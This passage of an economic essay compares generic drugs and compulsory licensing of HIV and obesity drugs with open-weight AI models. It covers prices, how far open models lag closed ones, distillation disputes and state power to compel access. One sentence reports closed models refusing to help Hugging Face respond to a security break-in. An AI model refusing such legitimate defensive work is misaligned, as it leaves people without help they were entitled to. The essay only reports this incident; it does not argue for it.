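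More than 40 drug companies went to court in 1998 to block the law, arguing that it broke both TRIPS and South Africa's constitution. The US government took their side and put South Africa on a list of countries with inadequate patent laws, a possible first step towards trade sanctions. AIDS activists responded by disrupting the presidential campaign of Vice President Al Gore, who had pressed South Africa to drop the law. In September 1999 the US government stopped pressing South Africa and the companies suspended their case.

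In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a three-drug combination to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 per person per year, and to governments for $600. The offer made it hard to argue that HIV drugs had to be expensive. Two months later, the companies dropped their suit against South Africa and paid the government's legal costs. That November, WTO members declared at Doha that TRIPS should not prevent governments from protecting public health.

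Cipla could make this offer because India did not yet patent drugs. Other Indian companies entered the market, and each had to undercut the others to win orders. Donors such as the Global Fund and the American programme PEPFAR then increasingly paid for larger orders, which spread the makers' fixed costs over more patients. Companies that had invented HIV drugs also cut their prices for poor countries, but about a decade later they were still asking around $1,033 a year for the standard treatment.

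The main HIV treatment today is a newer and better drug combination that costs less than $45 a year in most low- and middle-income countries. Its most important ingredient, dolutegravir, is still patented, so generic companies make it under voluntary licences. According to the United Nations programme UNAIDS, 31.6 million of the 40.8 million people with HIV were receiving treatment at the end of 2024.

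### The human cost of the wait

The virologist John Nkengasong and colleagues estimate that 12 million Africans died in the decade after treatment became available. This is roughly the continent's total AIDS deaths in those years, so it should count as an upper limit on the deaths that cheaper drugs could have prevented, because even with free drugs, clinics could not have found and treated everyone in time.

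Chigwedere and colleagues (2008) made a narrower estimate in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*. They compared the number of people South Africa treated between 2000 and 2005 with the number a realistic programme could have treated. That programme would have treated at most 5 per cent of those in need at first and half of them by 2005. They concluded that more than 330,000 people died because of the delay, losing about 2.2 million years of life at an average of 6.7 years each. They also concluded that 35,000 babies were born with HIV because the country was slow to give their mothers a preventive drug.

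Chigwedere and colleagues blamed the government of President Thabo Mbeki, who questioned whether HIV caused AIDS. They did not set out to measure the effect of patents, and their estimate starts in 2000, after the years when the drugs were most expensive. But it shows how many people a delay of a few years can kill in one country, even if a treatment programme would have begun slowly.

### Were patents really the obstacle?

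Attaran and Gillespie-White (2001) doubted that patents were keeping HIV drugs from Africans. In *Do Patents for Antiretroviral Drugs Constrain Access to AIDS Treatment in Africa?*, they checked the patent status of 15 HIV drugs in 53 African countries. Companies held only 172 of the 795 possible patents (one per drug per country), or about 22 per cent. Treatment was almost as rare in countries with few patents as in those with many. Attaran and Gillespie-White concluded that poverty, the cost of treatment and above all a lack of foreign aid mattered more than patents.

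Campaign groups, including Oxfam and South Africa's Treatment Action Campaign, replied that a simple count was misleading because it gave a small island the same weight as South Africa, where companies had patented most of the 15 drugs. The groups also pointed out that companies were more likely to patent the drugs doctors most wanted.

Even when only a small share of drugs is patented, patents can also block a much larger share of treatments, because patients need several drugs at once. If each drug has a 22 per cent chance of being under patent in a given country, and these chances are independent, a combination of three drugs has a 1 − 0.78³ = 53 per cent chance of including at least one patented drug. In practice the chances were not independent, and a doctor who could not use one combination might have been able to use another.

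A more basic problem is that the count covers only the countries where patients lived. Few African countries had companies able to make HIV drugs, so most had to import them. If India had granted patents on these drugs in the 1990s, a country such as Malawi could have found no cheap supplier even without patents of its own. Patents in South Africa could also affect neighbouring countries, because generic makers shut out of the region's largest market had fewer sales to cover their costs.

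Attaran and Gillespie-White were right that removing patents would not have been enough. Even at Cipla's price, most African governments could not afford to treat everyone who needed treatment, and the number of people on treatment rose quickly only once donors began to pay. But the donors' money would have treated far fewer people without generics. $1 billion buys a year of drugs for 100,000 people at $10,000 each, for 2.9 million at $350, and for 22 million at $45. The low price probably also helped persuade donors that treating millions of people was possible.

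*We Cannot Win the Access to Medicines Struggle Using the Same Thinking* (Krikorian and Torreele, 2021) argues that donor programmes treated high prices as a problem of the poorest countries and left companies' control over supply intact. People in middle-income countries, who make up three-quarters of the world's population, often could not benefit from the special prices. Even rich countries now struggle to pay for some new drugs. But the article also gives evidence that patents are only part of the problem. Old, cheap drugs such as penicillin run short too, because companies do not find them profitable enough to make.

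### Semaglutide loses its patents

Semaglutide is a more recent test of how generics affect prices. The Danish company Novo Nordisk sells it as Ozempic for diabetes and as Wegovy for weight loss. Wegovy became available in the United States in 2021 but didn't reach India until June 2025. Novo's Indian patent expired in March 2026, while its American patents last until the early 2030s, so Indians will have had generics for years before Americans do.

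In November 2025, before the patent expired, Novo cut the price of Wegovy in India by up to 37 per cent, facing competition from a rival weight-loss drug and the approaching generics. After the patent expired, Indian companies introduced cheaper versions. By October 2026, generics made up about 74 per cent of the semaglutide units sold in India each month, according to Business Standard's *Semaglutide mkt settles into steady growth six months after patent expiry* (2026). The change was much faster than for HIV drugs, probably because India's generic companies were already large and had known the expiry date for years.

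Generics have also gone on sale in Brazil and Canada, the Korean journalist 현 reported in August 2026 in *오젬픽 독점 끝났다···세마글루타이드 제네릭 경쟁 본격화*. Even after a patent expires, regulators must approve a company's version before it can be sold. The Indian company Dr. Reddy's has received approval in Brazil, according to BioSpectrum India's *Dr. Reddy’s receives marketing authorisation for generic semaglutide injection in Brazil*. In Canada, Novo had let its patent lapse years earlier by not paying a fee, but a separate rule kept generics out until January 2026 by stopping rivals from relying on Novo's trial data.

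It is less clear who is benefiting. *No longer just for the rich* (Mohan, 2026) reports that affordable generics are changing how India deals with obesity. But generics could take most of the market mainly because existing buyers of the brand switched to cheaper copies. Some new patients have certainly started treatment. *Why is India's obesity drug market thinning despite the GLP 1 rush?* (Business Today, 2026) reports that generics widened access and helped push yearly sales of semaglutide and similar drugs to nearly 20 billion rupees. By June, however, the first rush was fading, and companies were finding it harder to attract new obesity patients and keep them on the drug.

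Poorer countries may benefit less. Verma (2026), in *Why generic obesity drugs are unlikely to help those who need them*, argues that drug companies will still make access difficult there, even though these countries bear more of the burden of diseases such as diabetes. India has many drug makers and a large middle class that can pay for its own treatment. A small country with neither depends on a foreign generic company deciding that it is worthwhile to register the drug there.

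## Do open-weight models do for AI what generic drugs did for medicine?

Open-weight models do part of what generic drugs did for medicine. Many companies can sell the same capable model at a low price, and they can start within months of the release of the closed model it competes with, whereas a drug patent lasts 20 years. But unlike a generic drug, an open-weight model is a competitor to the best closed models, not a copy of one. The supply of open-weight models also depends on a few companies, most of them Chinese, that spend heavily on training and then give the models away.

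Martin Alderson (2026) argues in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that open-weight models limit what the makers of closed models can charge. Dozens of companies host open-weight models, generally for less than a tenth of the price of frontier models. Alderson expects a huge number of customers would switch if the leading labs raised their prices fivefold overnight, and this threat keeps prices down even though few customers act on it. The technology analyst Nick Patience (2026) agrees, writing in *Patience on AI* that open models "don't need to win market share to set the price". Alderson compares the labs to drug companies that cut an old drug's price when generics arrive and look to newer treatments for their profits.

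Drug companies have not always behaved this way. The original makers of HIV drugs were still charging far more than Cipla about a decade after its offer, so patients got cheap treatment mostly by taking the generic. An open-weight model can likewise help the people who use it even if it doesn't change the price of closed models.

### Prices and usage

Developers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word, at separate rates for input and output. The price below for Anthropic's leading public model comes from *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026), and the other prices come from *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026).

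| Model | Developer | Weights | Price per million tokens in | Price per million tokens out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Closed | $8 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Closed | $4 | $20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | Closed | $2 | $10 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | Open | $2 | $10 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the best open-weight model at the start of December 2026. It costs a quarter as much as Fable 5.2, so Alderson's "less than a tenth" does not hold for the best open models. The discount is close to the usual one on American generics but far smaller than the one on HIV drugs. Kimi also costs the same as Sol, a closed model. A low price per token can overstate the savings, because a model that costs a quarter as much per token but needs twice as many tokens for a job saves the customer only half.

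Closed models have become cheaper. Fable 5.2 costs 20 per cent less than the version before it. *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI halved the cost of two models for its top business customers, and Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 cost around 40 per cent less to run than Opus 5. Mills gives competition from open-weight developers as one reason. The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* reports that business customers speaking at a conference that month said open models and cheaper closed ones were holding down their costs.

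But closed labs undercut each other too. Mills describes how xAI launched a model with a low price as its selling point and lost much of that advantage within 24 hours. Supplying a given level of ability is also getting cheaper for technical reasons. The evidence on AI prices does not allow the kind of comparison that Duggan and colleagues made for Indian drugs, so it is hard to tell how much open models have lowered prices.

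The AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes in his newsletter Interconnects that costs fall steeply once an open model can do a task, while the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. The prices fit this pattern. Sol, which has an open rival of similar ability, is cheap. Fable 5.2 costs four times as much, although part of the difference may be that it takes more compute to run.

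Open models' share of usage looks large on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to the model they choose. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports that eight of the top ten models there by tokens handled in August 2026 had open weights, and that Chinese companies built seven of those eight. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* cites a report that Chinese open models' share of business usage on OpenRouter rose from 4.5 per cent in early 2025 to 63 per cent in mid-2026.

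OpenRouter probably attracts customers who shop around on price, and its figures leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT or buys directly from Anthropic. A survey of developers in the Mozilla report found a more even split, with 79 per cent using open models, 71 per cent using closed ones and half using both. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely to end up in a finished product. Many customers still pay for closed models. Patience reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45 per cent on the quarter before. Generic semaglutide, by contrast, took over most of the Indian market within months.

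### How a rival catches up

A company that makes a generic drug knows exactly what to copy, because the patent describes the molecule and chemists can analyse the pill. The remaining work is to find a cheap way of making it. An AI company cannot copy a closed model in this way because the weights never leave the owner's computers, so it has to build a different model with similar abilities.

A developer of open-weight models can begin with published research. Universities and companies describe many training methods openly, and the developer can also study and build on earlier open-weight models. It then trains its own model, which takes compute, data, skilled engineers and often some new ideas. The Chinese company DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 for its R1 model. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in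 reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and not to copying American rivals.

The company may also use distillation, which means asking a stronger model a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models. RedMonk cites Google's small Gemma models, distilled from Gemini, and Anthropic's Haiku, distilled from Opus. Alderson points out that distillation works only if the company already has a strong model to improve, so it saves some of the cost of training but cannot replace training.

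The closest medical equivalent to Moonshot's model is a second statin, a new molecule that treats the same condition in much the same way. A drug maker would normally patent the molecule, but Moonshot publishes the model's weights. The comparison with generics then works well, because every host can run the same model, just as every factory can make the same simvastatin. This gives customers some protection against the developer. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its price for output by a factor of between 2.3 and 4.6, according to Mozilla. A closed lab's customers would have had to pay the higher price or change models, but DeepSeek's customers could look for another company that hosted the same model.

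### Similar but not equivalent

A generic drug must contain the same active ingredient as the original. Before it goes on sale, regulators typically require a trial in which volunteers take both versions and researchers measure how much of the drug reaches the blood and how high its level peaks. For each measure, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the generic to the original must lie between 80 and 125 per cent.

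No regulator does this for AI models, and most published comparisons come from the developers. In tests by its developer, Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro is roughly level with Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models. Willison reports that the independent testing company Artificial Analysis gave Kimi 55 points at launch, compared with 58 for Opus 5.5 and 53 for Astra.

Averages like these can hide large differences between tasks. Mozilla's report compares Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, with closed models. On a test of carrying out tasks through a computer's command line, K3 scored 88.3 and the best closed model 88.8. But on professional work that experts graded, K3 was 92 points behind Anthropic's Fable 5 on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. Such a lead means that graders would prefer Fable's work in about

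1 / (1 + 10^(−92/400)) = 63%

of comparisons. Another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, found 41 per cent of the facts hidden in a very long text, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89 per cent.

CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI models, has run the closest thing to a regulator's test. It found GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI, similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, but similar in cybersecurity to a newer model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6. An open-weight model matches different closed models in different subjects, whereas a generic drug matches one original in everything it does, so a hospital or a bank would have to test the model on its own work. The research group Epoch AI did this with 11 tasks from its own staff's jobs, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined ones,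 where closed models did best.

Running a large open model is also expensive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). If each takes up half a byte, the weights alone fill 1.4 terabytes, more than four of Nvidia's B300 chips can hold. In late November 2026, renting one B300 cost $7.19 an hour (The Business Times, 2026, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*), so a server with eight would cost about $41,000 a month. At the price Moonshot charges for K3.1 Pro, the same money buys about four billion tokens of output, far more than a clinic or a small company is likely to need.

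Most users will therefore rent an open model from a host, much as they would rent a closed one. Smaller models need less hardware. Patience writes that Meta's Muse Spark Open runs on two powerful desktop computers, and Mozilla describes a model small enough for East African farmers to diagnose disease in cassava leaves on a phone with no signal. But small models are weaker. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best model that runs on a single chip scores 23 points below the leader.

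### How far behind are open models?

The best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed model on 3 December 2026, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Raschka used an index from Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale, and calculated

lag = today − T(s)

where *s* is the best open model's score and *T(s)* is the date when a public closed model first reached that score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

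The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by one day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Five days later, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which scores 368. That did not change the lag, which is counted from the day a closed model first reached Kimi's score, however far closed models have advanced since. A lag of 64 days is extremely short by the standards of medicine, although Kimi matched a model that Anthropic was about to replace.

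Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers can prepare for a public test, and its questions may end up in the training data, so the secret tests are probably a better guide to how a model will do on unfamiliar work.

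Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open models trailed closed ones in cybersecurity by six to seven months in October 2026. They used a version of Epoch AI's index that combines only cybersecurity tests. The best open model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between the closed models GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April). The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

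In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated from its own tests that the lag was four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Both cybersecurity estimates predate the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

All these figures compare open models with closed ones that outsiders could test. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. If Anthropic's staff had a model as good as Fable 5.1 for 60 days before its release, they were 153 days ahead of anyone relying on downloads in early December, not 93. Moonshot also has its models before it publishes them, so the gap between the two companies may be shorter than 153 days, but the public has to wait for both companies' releases.

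### Is distillation free-riding?

The closed labs object to rivals distilling their models without permission, and their terms of service generally forbid it. The economic argument against it is the one drug companies make for patents. A rival that distils a model avoids part of the development cost. Each customer it wins leaves the original developer with fewer sales to cover that cost, so the developer's break-even price rises just as competition pushes the market price down. If this happens to every new model, investors will have less reason to fund the next one.

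The dispute became political in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese labs that had built their models on "theft", and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's Fable, as Fedasiuk recounts. In September, RedMonk called the accusations of Chinese distillation unsubstantiated.

The labs also cite safety. A distilled model may have dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards, and nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. But safeguards can also block legitimate requests. According to RedMonk, when attackers broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open models, closed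 models refused to help the company respond, so it used a GLM model instead.

People who defend open models mostly base their case on competition. The investor Bill Gurley wrote that treating open models as a danger to license and contain goes against the free-market principles behind American innovation. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that beat American ones on price. Huang has a commercial interest in the debate because Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, but the labs have commercial interests too. Alderson expects that without open models, a handful of companies would raise prices to capture most of the value that AI now gives its users. Fedasiuk, who wants to punish the copying, still opposes a general ban on distillation because it would protect two or three frontier labs and hurt every other developer.

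Generic makers also free-ride, which the law allows once the patent has expired. The AI labs have no such period of protection against a rival that learns from their models' answers. But they have also published much less than a patent would require, so they are asking for patent-like protection without offering the same disclosure in return.

The harm from distillation depends on how much of the open models' progress comes from it. Fedasiuk thinks that American officials overestimate this, and that stopping distillation would slow Chinese labs but not halt them. He proposes sanctioning labs that obtain outputs through large-scale fraud and leaving ordinary distillation alone. That would protect the labs whose models are being distilled from the clearest abuse, while still leaving customers with open alternatives.

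### What could end the supply?

A generic company earns money on every pill it sells, but an open-weight developer earns nothing directly when another company hosts its model. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." Amazon has since released Ergo despite that objection. RedMonk lists several reasons for releasing open-weight models: Nvidia wants to sell more chips, Alibaba wants customers for its cloud, and the Chinese state subsidises its labs, partly through an $8 billion investment fund.

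Moonshot had a more immediate reason to publish Kimi K3's weights. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that demand for the model exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity, and that the company stopped taking new subscribers three days after the launch. Publishing the weights let other companies serve the customers that Moonshot couldn't.

These reasons can disappear. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing the weights. Moonshot put K3 under a more restrictive licence than K2. Meta, whose Llama models were once the best-known open ones, kept its Muse Spark model closed in the spring. But Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October, and DeepSeek has made its licence more permissive. Of the 96 models that RedMonk tracks, 51 per cent are open in some form.

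The closed labs' defences against distillation have also begun to slow their rivals. Z.AI planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date, partly because of these safeguards, according to an anonymous source in the Reuters report carried by the Business Times. The US chip rule of November 2026 is another threat because it restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that computing power entirely.

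Suppose Moonshot is the only open developer and is always 64 days behind on the day it publishes a model. The lag grows until the next release, so users are behind by an average of 64 days plus half the interval between releases. That is about five months if Moonshot releases a model every six months, and about eight months if it releases one every year. Other open developers would fill some of the gap, but the new rule and the safeguards affect several of them at once. With less compute and less distillation, Moonshot would probably also be more than 64 days behind on release day.

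American officials have also considered restricting demand for Chinese models. In late July 2026 the White House raised the idea of banning US companies from using them, according to RedMonk. Within about a week, 235 companies, including Google and OpenAI, had signed an open letter against restrictions on open models. Washington then decided against a ban, according to Mozilla. Some critics of China's lead want more American competition instead. For example, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights.

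A US ban would stop American companies from hosting Chinese models, and some of their foreign customers would lose a cheap supplier. A university in Kenya could still run Kimi on its own server, and models people have already downloaded would keep working whatever the US government or Moonshot decided. If new releases stopped, those models would remain as useful as they are now for simple medical questions or translation, but they would fall further behind the frontier every month.

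## Can a government compel access to a drug or an AI model?

A government can issue a compulsory licence, which lets another company make a patented drug without the patent holder's consent. The law on this is well developed, and governments have issued dozens of these licences, mostly for HIV drugs. If new open-weight models stopped appearing, some governments might want to do the same with a closed model. But a compulsory licence works by lifting a legal ban on copying, and a legal ban is not the main obstacle to copying a closed model.

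### What TRIPS allows

Article 31 of the WTO's TRIPS agreement sets the conditions for compulsory licences, which let a government authorise the use of a patent without the owner's consent. A company must normally first ask the patent owner for a licence on reasonable commercial terms. A government can skip this step in an emergency, or when it wants the drug for public non-commercial use, such as free treatment in public hospitals. The licence may cover only the purpose for which the government granted it, and it cannot be exclusive. The owner must receive "adequate remuneration" and can ask a court or another independent body to review the decision and the payment. World Health Organization guidance suggests a royalty of no more than 2 to 4 per cent of the generic's price.

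Poorer countries were unsure how freely they could use this power. The United States had opposed South Africa's attempt to get cheaper HIV drugs, but after the anthrax attacks of 2001 it briefly threatened to override Bayer's patent on ciprofloxacin. Weber and Mills (2010) argue in *A one-time-only combination* that this threat undermined the United States' moral authority to demand concessions from countries with far worse health problems. As the MSF Access Campaign points out, the Doha Declaration, adopted that November, confirmed that licences are not limited to emergencies or particular diseases. The declaration also gave the least developed countries until 2016 to start enforcing drug patents, a deadline that WTO members have since extended to 2033.

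Doha left a problem unsolved for countries with no drug factories. Article 31(f) requires production under a compulsory licence to be mainly for the domestic market. A country without factories could issue a licence and find no one to use it, because a factory abroad could export only the smaller part of what it made. In August 2003, WTO members agreed to waive this limit for exports to countries that cannot make a drug themselves. The importing country tells the WTO which drug it needs and how much, and the exporting country issues a licence for that amount. The waiver became Article 31*bis* in 2017, the only amendment to TRIPS so far.

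### One order for Rwanda

The export route has worked once. Canada passed a law to implement it in May 2004, and the law took effect a year later, according to the Government of Canada's *Report on the Statutory Review of Sections 21.01 to 21.19* (2007). At the request of Médecins Sans Frontières, the Canadian company Apotex combined three HIV drugs in a single tablet, which Canada's regulator approved in July 2006. But no eligible country would tell the WTO that it wanted the tablets, and Médecins Sans Frontières gave up its planned order.

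Elliott (2008), in *Delivery past due*, thinks fear of retaliation was probably one reason. Canadian law made Apotex name the importing country to the patent owners at least 30 days before it could get a licence. This gave the owners and their governments time to press that country to withdraw.

Rwanda finally came forward in July 2007, after the Clinton Foundation intervened. According to the campaign group KEI, Apotex wrote to three patent owners on 13 July but failed to get voluntary licences. On 19 September it received a compulsory licence for 15.6 million tablets, enough to treat about 21,000 people for a year. Rwanda then held an international tender, which Apotex won at $0.195 a tablet, or about $142 per patient per year. The lowest publicly reported generic price at the time was $176. The first shipment left in September 2008. IP-Watch (2009) reported that the second shipment, a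 year later, was the last.

Canada's licensing step took just over two months, but five years passed between the WTO decision and the first shipment. Much of that time was spent passing the law, approving the tablet and waiting for a country willing to import it. Apotex said it would not use the system again unless Canada changed it. The licence covered a fixed quantity for one country and lasted at most two years, so any further order would have meant starting the process again.

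Countries could also buy more easily from India, where the older HIV drugs had no patents. That option does not cover most drugs invented since India changed its law, so poorer countries may need the export route more in future. In 2021 Bolivia asked for a Covid-19 vaccine made in Canada. The request failed because the vaccine was not on the list of products eligible under Canadian law.

### Efavirenz in Thailand and Brazil

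A licence to supply a country's own patients is much simpler. Thailand and Brazil had both promised free HIV treatment and wanted a cheaper supply of efavirenz, a drug sold by the American company Merck. Thailand's health ministry was considering efavirenz for patients starting treatment but failed to negotiate a lower price in 2004 and 2005, according to *Government use licenses in Thailand*. In November 2006 the government authorised imports of generic efavirenz under a patent law that let any ministry use a patent to provide a public service. By January 2008 Thailand had issued licences for seven drugs, according to another article also titled *Government use licenses in Thailand*.

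Brazil was paying Merck $580 per patient per year in 2006. That was less than the $697 Merck charged middle-income countries with similar rates of HIV, but more than generic makers charged, according to *Evolution of Antiretroviral Drug Costs in Brazil*. When talks with Merck failed, the government issued a compulsory licence in May 2007 and imported an Indian generic for less than a third of Merck's price. *Compulsory Licenses for Cancer Drugs* puts the saving at about $30 million a year.

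The US government put Thailand on its Priority Watch List in 2007, citing the country's licences, and did so again in 2008 after Thailand licensed three cancer drugs. Weber and Mills write that a listing stifles trade talks and worries other countries that might want to issue licences. Abbott, another American company, refused to launch several new drugs in Thailand after the government licensed one of its HIV drugs, so Thai patients got that drug more cheaply but had to wait for others.

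Thailand's licences may have helped patients elsewhere. In April and July 2007, a few months after Thailand licensed Abbott's HIV drug, the company offered it at lower prices to 40 more low- and middle-income countries. The timing suggests a connection, though campaigners and other governments were also pressing Abbott.

### How often governments use the power

*TRIPS flexibilities help change policy and practice to increase access to medicines* (Dunn, ’t Hoen and colleagues, 2026) counted 149 cases between 2001 and 2024 in which a government issued a compulsory licence, announced plans to, or received a formal request for one.

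| Period | Cases | Licence issued | No licence | Still pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2016 | 113 | 79 | 34 | 0 |
| 2017–2024 | 36 | 12 | 15 | 9 |

Among settled cases, the share that led to a licence fell from 70 per cent in 2005–2014 to 44 per cent in 2015–2024. Issuing a licence does not mean that the government went on to buy the drug. Recent cases often concern expensive drugs for cancer and rare diseases, and high-income countries' share of all cases rose from 15 per cent to 54 per cent between the two periods.

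The study's count includes requests that didn't lead to a licence, so it doesn't support the claim in Medicines Law & Policy's press statement on the study, *Legal tools that lower medicines prices have expanded access to medicines*, that high-income countries *issued* over half of the past decade's licences. Over the whole period, 42 per cent of cases in high-income countries led to a licence, compared with 65 per cent in developing countries.

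Considering a compulsory licence can also help a government even if it never issues one. Of the 49 cases that ended without a compulsory licence, 23 ended with an offer from the patent owner: 14 price cuts, eight voluntary licences and a donation. *The case for compulsory licensing during COVID-19* notes that public discussion of a licence has sometimes been enough to get a discount. Only three of the 32 cases that campaigners started led to a compulsory licence, while eight led to a discount or donation.

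The effect of threatening a compulsory license is harder to judge. In 2005 several governments threatened to override Roche's patents on its flu drug Tamiflu by licensing other manufacturers. *Tracking Global Compulsory Licensing Trends in Biopharmaceuticals*, from the think tank CSIS, treats this as a failure because none of those governments secured extra supplies that way and access improved only after Roche chose to license manufacturers in China and India. But Roche made that choice while facing the threats, so they may well have influenced it.

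Threatening to issue a compulsory licence also carries risks. When Colombia considered one for the cancer drug imatinib in 2016, American pressure included a threat to withdraw support for the country's peace process, according to Dunn and colleagues. Colombia did issue a compulsory licence for the HIV drug dolutegravir in 2023. Companies often exclude upper-middle-income countries like Colombia from voluntary licences.

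### Do licences lower prices?

*What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines?*, a review of earlier research, concludes that compulsory licences and threats to issue them lower prices and increase availability. But much of the older evidence only compared prices before and after a licence, at a time when HIV drugs were getting cheaper almost everywhere.

Martin‐Bassols, Serra‐Burriel and Vokinger (2026), in *The Effects of Compulsory Licensing*, tried to separate the two. They studied 39 compulsory licences for 21 HIV drugs in 11 countries, using sales data from 2002 to 2022. Like Duggan and colleagues in their study of Indian patents, they compared changes in prices and sales with those for unaffected drugs, in this case HIV drugs in 61 countries that had issued no such licence.

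Licences lowered prices by 0.19 standard deviations and raised consumption by 0.21. A standard deviation measures how widely prices or sales vary, so these figures are not percentages. Both estimates are imprecise, with the 95 per cent interval for prices running from −0.36 to −0.02. Consumption rose gradually over several years, perhaps because clinics and supply chains took time to expand.

Thailand issued 20 of the 39 licences. In the other ten countries, the estimated rise in consumption was only 0.10, and the data are consistent with no rise. The study is therefore good evidence about Thailand but fairly weak evidence about other countries.

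Governments do not issue licences at random, and this can bias the results in either direction. Thailand had promised HIV treatment to everyone who needed it in 2003, so consumption would probably have risen even without a licence. But a licence in one country may also lower prices in the countries used for comparison. Suppose a licence cuts a drug's price from $600 to $200, and the worried patent owner cuts it from $600 to $400 elsewhere. The comparison then gives an effect of $200, when the true effect is $400. A country that obtained a discount by threatening a licence is also counted as having had no licence.

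The sales data, which cover ordinary sales to pharmacies and hospitals, also leave out central government tenders and drugs paid for by donors. Governments often issue licences in order to buy generics through a tender, so the study may have missed many of the patients who benefited.

### Does compulsion harm innovation?

CSIS argues that the risk of a compulsory licence makes returns on research less certain and can discourage investment, even if the patent owner receives royalties. This is plausible, but CSIS gives no estimate of how much research has been lost.

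The best-known historical evidence comes from the First World War, when the United States seized German-owned patents and licensed many of them to American companies. *Compulsory Licensing: Evidence from the Trading with the Enemy Act* (Moser and Voena, 2012) compared narrow fields of chemistry with and without these licences. Patenting by American inventors rose by about 20 per cent in the licensed fields. American companies seem to have learned from making the German inventions and then developed their own.

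That finding answers only part of the objection. It shows that copying can help the copying country invent, but the Germans had made their inventions before anyone could foresee the seizure. A drug company today can consider how governments treat patents before deciding what to research.

How much a licence discourages research should depend mainly on the size of the market. If low-income countries bring in 2 per cent of a drug's profit and licences remove nine-tenths of that, the company loses 1.8 per cent of its profit on the drug. The same policy in the United States or Germany could determine whether a drug is worth developing, so the concern about research becomes more serious as rich countries show more interest in licences. Martin‐Bassols and colleagues found little evidence about how licences affect research. They cite theoretical work in which the option of compulsory licensing can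 strengthen the incentive to invent by opening markets that companies would otherwise not serve.

Abbott's response in Thailand is probably the more pressing worry for a poor country. Companies already launch late where they expect to earn little, and a compulsory licence gives them another reason to stay away.

### When copying takes more than permission

Brazil could replace Merck's efavirenz without Merck's help because Indian companies already knew how to make the drug, and patents describe inventions publicly anyway. The same compulsory licensing power would apply to a patented pill that AI had helped to design.

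Access to biologic drugs and vaccines is harder to compel, because a company may hold dozens of patents on one product and still keep secret how to make it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Moderna promised not to enforce its vaccine patents but refused to share its manufacturing methods with Afrigen, a South African company working with the World Health Organization. The refusal delayed Afrigen's work until the US National Institutes of Health, which had helped develop the vaccine, provided some of the know-how.

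A closed AI model is an extreme case of this problem. Software and algorithms are often hard to patent, so developers rely on trade secrets. TRIPS protects information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The protection covers theft and breach of contract, but it does not stop a rival from working out the same thing independently. Whether copyright also covers weights is unsettled. These legal protections matter less than hosting, because even if a government let anyone copy Fable 5.2, nobody outside Anthropic would have the weights.

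The closest equivalent to a patent licence might be a law that makes developers' contractual bans on distillation unenforceable. Like a patent licence, it would remove a legal obstacle but leave rivals to do the copying. Developers could still block accounts they suspected of distillation, and rivals would get a different model with only some of the original's abilities.

### Could a government order a company to share its secrets?

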